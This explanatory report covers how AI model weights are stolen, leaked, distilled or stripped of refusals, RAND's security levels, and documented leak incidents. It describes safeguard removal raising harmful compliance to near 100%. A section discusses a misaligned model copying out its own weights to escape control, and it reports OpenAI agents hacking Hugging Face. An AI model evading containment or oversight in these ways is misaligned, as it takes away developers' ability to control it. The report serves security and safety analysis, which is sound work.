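# Stolen and modified AI models and the spread of unsafe copies

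## What is an unsafe copy of an AI model?

An unsafe copy of an AI model is one that runs without the safeguards its developer intended, under the control of someone the developer cannot stop. Such copies can exist because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a file that people can steal, publish, duplicate and alter. Most of the copies that researchers can count come from models that developers published on purpose and other people downloaded and changed.

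### Weights, and what training puts into them

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass signals to the next layer through connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and current models have billions or even trillions of weights. An algorithm sets these weights during training, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts how passages from an enormous body of text continue, and when it predicts badly, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting *base model* has learned a great deal about language and the world, including chemistry and computer security, but it has no settled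 habit of answering questions or declining them.

Developers add those habits afterwards. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, such as legal documents or radiology reports. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones. *Safety training* uses the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It slightly changes the numbers in the model's file rather than adding a separate set of rules, so anyone who can change those numbers can, at least in principle, change what the model refuses.

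Running the model takes little beyond that file. A program loads the weights into a computer's memory, turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers and gets a probability for every possible next word fragment. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For common model designs, this program is public and fairly short. The person running it needs neither the training data nor the data centre that did the training. The file contains the result of hundreds of millions of dollars of development and fits on a few disks.

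Hardware still limits who can run a model. A model with 70 billion weights, at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. *Quantisation* shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes, and an 8-billion-weight model takes up 4 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop. A model of 2.8 trillion weights would need about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits. That is out of reach for someone at home, but not for anyone who can rent enough machines. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls this hardware requirement "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property".

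### One request, three settings

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, since most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and training code private. Between the two, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model but keep the altered version on the company's own machines.

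The choice determines which safeguards apply to a user. A copy of the weights keeps the model's safety training but not its *external safeguards*, which are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider uses around the model. Suppose someone asks for an email made to look like it came from a bank, to trick customers into giving up their passwords.

On a provider's service, an input filter may block the request before the model processes it. If the request gets through, the model will probably refuse because of its safety training, and if clever wording gets around the refusal, an output filter may still catch the answer. The provider can also keep a record of requests. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned and reported the accounts of users it found misusing its models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

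On a downloaded model, the same request goes straight to the weights. The model may well still refuse, but its safety training is the only safeguard. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the model can trivially switch it off. The user can also reword the request five hundred times overnight without anyone noticing.

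A *refusal-stripped model* is an open-weight model that someone has changed so that it no longer refuses. Such a model writes the email. Alice (2026), a security vendor, put harmful requests to several open-weight models before and after removing their refusals, and the share they answered rose from 5.8% to 98.0%. For phishing, the kind of fraud in this example, it reached 100%. A vendor has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but a separate test had similar results. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports on 27 models. The two that were refusal-stripped complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

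The same test also gives reason not to idealise the intact models. Across the whole sample, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Presenting an identical request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so the safer models were not all open or all closed. The test used single questions without follow-up, so it gives little evidence of how much a provider's monitoring would catch over weeks of use. The results do suggest that the gap between a supervised model and an unsafe copy depends heavily on how good the original safeguards were. Removing safeguards can also damage a model, as *Guardrails Under Test* notes, and a model that complies may still give a bad answer.

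### Four routes to uncontrolled use

Someone who wants to use a capable model without its developer monitoring them has four options. Three of these leave the actor with quite different things, even though all three are easy to label "theft".

An intruder or a disloyal employee who copies a closed model's weights has the complete model, with all its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that they reached partially created AI models in some cases. Those models were unfinished and held by a hosting company rather than a leading laboratory, and access to them does not prove that anyone copied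 them.

Stealing access to a model gives an attacker less than stealing its weights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the Fireworks intruders also took "secrets", digital keys that let a person or program into a service. With a working key, an attacker can send requests to a model at someone else's expense. But the attacker has no copy of the weights, any filters around the model keep running, and the key stops working once the company revokes it, which Fireworks began doing.

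*Distillation* means training one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". The student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour without receiving its weights. How well it does this depends partly on how many answers its makers can collect and how much computing power they have. Companies often distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for covert copying, often in breach of the teacher's terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes one campaign of over 13 million exchanges to the Chinese developer MiniMax. OpenAI has made a similar accusation about people associated with another Chinese firm, Moonshot AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's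 Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. Both accusations come from competitors and rest largely on the accusers' own records.

The safety worry is that the student picks up the teacher's abilities but not its refusals. The Frontier Model Forum says only that the copying happens without *necessarily* replicating the safety measures. Whoever trains the student decides how much safety training it gets, and a company accused of distillation can still release a model that refuses. MiniMax, one such company, ranked close behind Claude and Falcon3 in the terrorism test, though it is unclear whether the MiniMax model tested had learned from Claude's answers.

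People can modify published weights without breaking in or deceiving anyone. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a research team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that people could tamper with every one to get past its protections.

| Route | What the actor ends up with | Can the developer withdraw it? |
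|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete closed model, without external safeguards; its safety training is open to removal | No |
| Stolen access | Use of a model on the provider's machines, with any external safeguards still running | Yes, by revoking the key or closing the account |
| Imitation by distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities; its refusals depend on whoever trains it | No; the developer can only cut off further answers |
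| Modification of published weights | The complete open-weight model, with refusals weakened or gone | No |

One route can lead to another. Someone with stolen keys could collect a model's answers for distillation, and a thief who has a closed model's weights could remove its refusals, much as hobbyists do with models whose weights are published.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected file, but it could not make anyone install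 it or delete the old one.

Bengio and colleagues note that removing a file from a model-hosting website deters casual users. It does much less to stop a determined person, because others may have saved the file privately or posted it elsewhere. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of models modified to stop refusing requests, found that quantised copies posted from other people's accounts stay online after the original is removed.

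A leak is as permanent as a deliberate release, and is probably worse when the models are equally capable. A developer who plans to publish a model can first filter dangerous material out of the training data, or attack the model to see what a hostile user could get out of it. Developers of closed models may test just as hard, but they rely on filters and monitoring to catch what the safety training misses, and a stolen copy runs without those protections.

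A copy outside its developer's control can last indefinitely, but it gets none of the developer's later improvements and does nothing until somebody runs it. Many people lack the hardware to run the largest models, but they may not need it if even one host offers access. *Guardrails Under Test* raises the possibility of a leading model with its safeguards removed running as an online service from a permissive jurisdiction, open to anyone with an account.

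### What the word "unsafe" describes

A copy can count as unsafe even if its holder means no harm. People modify open-weight models to serve neglected languages, draft legal documents or take medical notes, and they run them on their own machines to keep sensitive data in-house. Some have good reasons to want fewer refusals. According to CBS News, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on Claude models misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack. 10a Labs examined applications built on refusal-stripped models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve lawful or harmful ends.

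The holder of a model may not know that its safeguards are gone. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that ordinary fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing one can weaken the built-in protections without reducing performance. A firm that adapts a model for customer service could therefore end up with an unsafe copy by accident. According to the guidance, a system's risk also depends on its use and the surrounding controls, not just its openness. Inspecting the weights cannot distinguish a refusal-stripped model on a security researcher's isolated computer from the identical file in a fraudster's hands.

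For the same reason, the number of unsafe copies does not measure the danger. People worry that a small share of *non-compliant actors* (people, firms or states that do not follow the safety rules others accept) is enough to defeat everyone else's caution. If models are easy to copy and impossible to recall, a single publisher or thief might undo the restraint of a whole industry. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as showing the limits of safeguards that developers control.

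The claim is plausible, but irreversibility alone is not enough to establish it. The escaped model must also be capable enough to matter, and it must arrive before defenders have adapted to what it can do. Its holder needs hardware to run it, or a host willing to run it for them. The copy must also let that person do more than they already could with a search engine and tools anyone can buy.

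## How can model weights be stolen, and what would stop it?

To steal a closed model, an attacker has to reach a machine that holds its weights and then get a very large file out. Work on preventing this still builds on a framework from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND developed it from the security literature and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists. The framework lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold off one class.

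### Nine kinds of attack

Four of the categories are standard computer security problems. An attacker may exploit a software flaw to run their own code on the developer's machines, or obtain *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that prove a user's identity. They may also attack the system that checks credentials, or bypass it, for example by finding a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

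An attacker who cannot get in directly can use a *supply chain* attack, which first compromises software, equipment or services that the developer gets from other firms. Attacks through people are a separate category, and include bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting an accomplice hired. Physical attacks range from slipping past door controls to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Another category includes wiretaps and *side channels*, which are by-products of a machine's operation, such as electromagnetic emissions or sound, that reveal information. The last category is specific to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to rebuild a model from its answers without access to the original file.

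RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, or if enough of its experts said the method existed or was likely to work soon. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. By their ratings, eight of the 38 methods are likely feasible only for states. The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and weaker attackers, but they differed widely on side channels and how many undisclosed software flaws a state holds. RAND suspects that the ratings understate what the strongest attackers can do, because the public learns only of attacks that someone detects and discloses. That seems reasonable, though it also means that outsiders can't easily check the ratings for states.

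Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer could have excellent network security and still lose its weights to an administrator who takes a bribe.

### A secret that has to be in use

A developer can't keep weights locked away while using them, because they have to be in the memory of every machine that is running the model, and a popular model runs on many machines at once. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection, each with its own staff, software and connections: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model itself. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still had weights on researchers' laptops in May 2025.

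Encryption can protect model weights on disk and in transit between machines, but the chip has to do its calculations on the decrypted weights. Someone who controls the machine at that moment can try to read them from memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this. The hardware keeps the key, decrypts the weights inside a protected area and runs only approved code there, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read them.

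RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. It still had gaps two years later. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs do not claim to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. Current designs also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

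Weights are easier to protect than most secrets in one respect, because hardly anyone needs to read them. Customers only need the model's answers, and most researchers only need to run or adjust it. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let people do this work without giving them the file. But many research tools, including popular ones for finding faults in a model or studying its inner workings, require full access to the weights. A developer who adopts the interfaces has to replace those tools or confine them to a sealed room.

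### What each level adds

RAND's scale has five classes of attacker, from a hobbyist working for a weekend to a national intelligence agency's top project. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the same classes. The table gives the most that an attacker in each class would spend on one operation. The security levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3 in place.

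| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls and logs, two-step login, regular updates, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests, staff on call day and night |
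| SL3 | Criminal groups: ten professionals, several months, $1 million. Also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access | A few central storage sites, interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people, staff screening |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Weights on isolated machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
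| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | A network cut off from the outside, defences against side channels, mathematically verified hardware |

SL1 and SL2 consist of good practice applied thoroughly, and RAND's experts mostly agreed on what the two levels should include. However, SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks for a system at that level.

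At SL3, the developer must assume the attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or as an intruder using an employee's account. In RAND's example limits, up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights in a restricted way, up to 50 can access the weights directly in an isolated room, and up to 20 can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must also approve any full copy. Staff with access are screened every six months. RAND also suggests planting fake copies of the weights that raise an alarm when opened, although many of its experts thought such traps don't work.

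RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. A state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, so the developer has to expect some layers to fail. At SL4 the developer also stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose machines at critical points. It bans phones near the weights, employs about 100 security staff and lets them veto product decisions.

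RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

### The case for a slow connection

Leading models take up a terabyte or more, and a thief has to move all that data. Transferring one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so an intruder could finish overnight. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, and the intruder has to go unnoticed the whole time.

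RAND's example limits are far stricter than that. At SL4, the total data leaving a protected site each year, over all its connections, stays below 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second, and a complete copy would take 20 years. The limit has to be in the hardware, for instance in a cable that cannot carry more, because an intruder who takes over the software could switch off a limit set there.

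But a thief may not need the whole file. They could copy a quantised version, which is much smaller and may still work well. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", only some of which process any given word, and a quarter of such a model might already be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would reduce the 20 years to two.

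RAND's figures are illustrations, and they are not all consistent. One option at SL3 limits everyone who runs their own code on the weights to a combined output of 1% of the file per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with up to 50 accounts. That would let a single researcher take out 12 gigabytes in a year, and all 50 together take out 600. A developer would have to work out its own limits from the size of its model and the number of people who might collude.

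A bandwidth cap protects small models much less than large ones. A thief could copy a 70-billion-weight model, quantised to 35 gigabytes, in under five minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or in a little over three days at 1 megabit per second. RAND concedes that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

Output limits can also interfere with a developer's business. A cap of 13 kilobits per second allows roughly 270 words of plain text per second, shared among all the users a site serves. Compression would stretch this somewhat, but a busy chatbot needs far more. A developer could run many sites, each with its own cap, but each site would hold another copy of the weights to guard. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging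 by these figures, a cap probably suits a model that a few hundred researchers use internally much better than one that serves the public.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind models that developers use internally. Their standard is a preliminary version (0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads. About 100 technical specialists from AI developers, data-centre firms and government take part in the Task Force. It wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It expects a developer to need SL5 when it comes close to automating its own AI research. A model that can do such research may be worth more to its developer when used internally than when sold to customers, and rival states would have a strong incentive to steal it.

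The design centres on *weight enclaves*, groups of machines with direct access to the protected model. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can write code and try it out there. The rest of the research happens on a larger network around the enclaves, which may link several sites over encrypted lines but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

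Hardware caps the traffic out of each enclave, so that extracting the weights would take too long to be useful, even if the other defences fail and nobody notices. Larger transfers have to go by encrypted disk. The cap works only if the model is much bigger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers will need other controls if it isn't. They suggest reducing the output first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

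The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, shielding against radio emissions, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. At least two people with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else. Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data.

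Developers cannot put much of this in place after an emergency has begun. A shielded building takes years to plan and construct. Chip makers also need years to develop new security features, and customers cannot influence a design once it is finished. Vetting staff and establishing reliable suppliers also take time. The draft therefore concentrates on measures with long lead times and leaves many other necessary controls to later versions.

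Some open questions could change the whole plan. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. They also doubt that current methods can reliably detect training data that an adversary has planted to sabotage a model. If long-distance lines cannot be secured against a state, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites, or may have to carry disks between them, perhaps daily. The acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their involvement suggests that the companies are interested, but it does not commit either to adopting the standard.

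### A model that copies itself out

A model could also steal its own weights. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments inside a developer's network has some of a trusted employee's access, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider. To escape, it would have to reach its weights, get them past the network's limits, find outside hardware large enough to run them, and avoid being shut down there. Defences against human thieves help with the first two steps. A cap on outgoing traffic, for example, works no matter who is sending. RAND's SL4 also calls for staff to test the isolation by placing a program inside the protected area that tries to replicate itself and contact the outside. The draft standard does not yet include measures designed specifically for misaligned models. OpenAI's agents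 did break into Hugging Face, but that is a different task from stealing their own weights and continuing to run elsewhere. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that strong containment could delay an escape but that nothing would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, a forecast that nobody can test yet.

### How far developers have got

In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have been starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that the companies had not stated their levels publicly.

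She was well placed to judge, since the Task Force works with the companies' security staff, but she also had a cause to promote, and her estimate is now more than a year old. If it still roughly holds, leading developers can stop most opportunists and some criminal groups and insiders, but would probably lose their weights to a capable state that made a serious attempt. The 2026 draft does not rate individual companies, but its target of 2028 or 2029 implies a judgment that nobody has SL5 yet.

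### Know-how leaks more easily than weights

Even if a developer secures its weights, others may obtain the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for this knowledge, which includes techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models.

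Most of the defences described so far depend on weights being a large file in a few known places. An insight may be a few lines of code or a remark at a conference, and it can be found in documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has worked with it. A cap that would make copying out a one-terabyte model take 20 years would let a page of text through in about two seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a breakthrough compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

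The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Most carry over from the earlier work on weights, but six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and learning it from former employees. The 20 participating experts worried most about people, including those who give something away without meaning to. Some methods, such as using exposed passwords, were feasible even for amateurs.

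The main defence is *compartmentalisation*, or dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. At the second level, this is an informal habit of not sharing sensitive results too widely. By the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff face restrictions on travel, publications and working from home. At the fifth, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and employees might have to live on site. These rules hamper research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

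Whoever has stolen weights can run the model immediately, whereas using a stolen training method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. The method can, however, improve every model its new owner builds. For unsafe copies, stolen weights are therefore the more direct danger. Stolen methods matter mainly because they help a well-equipped rival train a capable model of its own.

### Can a developer keep out a determined state?

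RAND's experts disagreed fundamentally about how much security would stop attackers. At one extreme, some thought security level 3 (SL3) was enough to stop every attacker. At the other, some believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The optimistic extreme is hard to reconcile with past breaches. RAND lists breaches at American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. RAND considers it infeasible, with standard products and practices, to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. But these breaches don't establish the pessimistic view either. They show that strong organisations lose secrets, but most secrets are far smaller than a terabyte, and none of the breaches tested a hardware cap on outgoing data. The cap is the best reason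 to think that weights are easier to defend than most secrets. It can't stop an attacker from walking out with a disk, so the draft standard also includes guards, vetting and rooms where nobody works alone.

How much strict security would slow research is just as contested. Thiergart, who wants SL5, thinks that copying government practice wholesale would fail because official clearances take too long and the compartmentalisation usual in secret programmes would reduce productivity too much. Many of the industry's engineers are not American citizens, and hardly any of them want to move to a data centre in the desert. She wants the industry to adapt government methods where it can and otherwise invent new ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found some agreement between the two camps among their experts. Those who wanted strict measures accepted that they would be expensive, and those who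 stressed the expense generally accepted that the measures were necessary for strong security. They disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the expense.

These are opinions about the burden of security from people with different professional backgrounds, not measurements of lost research time. They suggest that the answer depends on what is being protected. A developer can put its most capable model in an enclave and leave older ones on ordinary servers, or protect its weights more strictly than its know-how. Weights are also easier to protect than know-how, because a developer can restrict access to a file without restricting what its researchers say to each other.

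Imperfect security may still deter a state from stealing a model. If the theft would take several years and hundreds of millions of dollars, the state might do better to train its own model or wait until someone publishes a comparable one. Thiergart makes the more modest point that developers can at least make attacks much more expensive.

For the spread of unsafe copies, SL3 may matter more than the levels above it. A state that steals a leading model has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would give every rival the same advantage. A criminal group can sell what it steals, and a disgruntled employee can put it online. Stopping those two is much easier than stopping a state, but if Thiergart's estimate was right, most leading developers had not yet managed it in 2025.

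## Which thefts and leaks are on the public record?

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The incidents since Bengio and colleagues' report have involved other things, such as access to a model, customers' unfinished models and recordings of meetings. The two well-known leaks of complete models involved weights that the developers had given to selected outsiders.

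| Case | What got out | Through whom |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | An employee, now in the courts on appeal |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Complete weights | Probably a researcher with approved access |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 from internal chat | An outside intruder |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | An employee of an early-access customer |
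| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, but no weights as far as is known | A contractor and a group of outsiders |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026, two breaches | Keys, customer data and incomplete models | Criminals, in one case by way of a cloud provider |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Recordings of meetings, according to prosecutors | An employee, who denies the charge |

In most of these cases, the way in was a person or company that already had some legitimate access.

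### Outsiders with early access

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights if they accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to approve researchers, but within days hobbyists had the smallest model running on a laptop. The files were base models with little or no safety training, so the leak's main effect was that Meta no longer controlled who used them. That June, two US senators wrote to the company to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak had given the public roughly similar access a few months early.

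The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. A model with 70 billion weights appeared on Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's unreleased models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Only quantised versions got out, but hobbyists converted one back into a form suitable for further training and published altered models based on it. The case illustrates RAND's warning that a thief may not need the full file. Mensch did not demand that the copy be removed, but suggested, apparently as a joke, that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

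Both developers had handed over the files themselves. Anthropic was more careful with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 outside organisations access for defensive work, but did not give them the weights. A small group in a private online chat still began using the model on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

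*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group guessed the model's web address using that person's access and information about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, a firm that supplies AI training services. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect beyond one vendor's systems.

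The group stole access to the model and reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. The incident shows how hard it is to restrict a model to trusted users when there are many of them. David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That claim is much less certain, because the group had help from a contractor and its success is not evidence that anyone else got in.

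### Employees

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on systems for its AI data centres. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They described the infrastructure used to build AI models, not the models themselves, and Ding was looking for backers to help him build similar infrastructure. He founded a company in China, and one of its documents, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform.

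Google did not catch the uploads until December 2023, about a year and a half after they began. According to the prosecutors' charges, summarised in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding told a Google investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched his company at an investor conference, and someone alerted the FBI.

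In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Descriptions of the case as theft on behalf of China are now out of date. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

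Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The sanctions do not revive the espionage charges, which require proof of what Ding himself knew or intended.

The case at OpenAI is much less settled. On 30 September 2026, the company found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October, and the company dismissed him. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding the device, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests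 Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

Early coverage suggested espionage. A court filing described frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. But the filing did not say that the royal had told him to record anything or steal information (Cybernews, *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, 2026). His lawyer stressed to The National that the only charge was under a law on recording conversations (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026).

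Prosecutors have since said that they are "not aware of any" evidence that he committed espionage, stole trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that on 24 November the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay. The charge concerns only the recordings, so the trial may never explain why he had the trade-secret material.

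A microphone can pick up research insights but not model weights, and some OpenAI staff had long thought such insights were too easy to get.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express that draws on five people familiar with the matter. Some of these employees came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, made the same complaint publicly, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

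According to the complaints, OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Research documents were on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees often modified the isolated test environments for new models, and the changes were not always checked for security flaws. The size and disorder of the code may once have slowed a spy down, but an AI agent can now search through it.

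In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only chat channels open to the whole company, but this did little to reassure people who thought those channels contained too much. Later that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" to some board members.

OpenAI replies that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It says its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither weights nor critical details of its models. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security.

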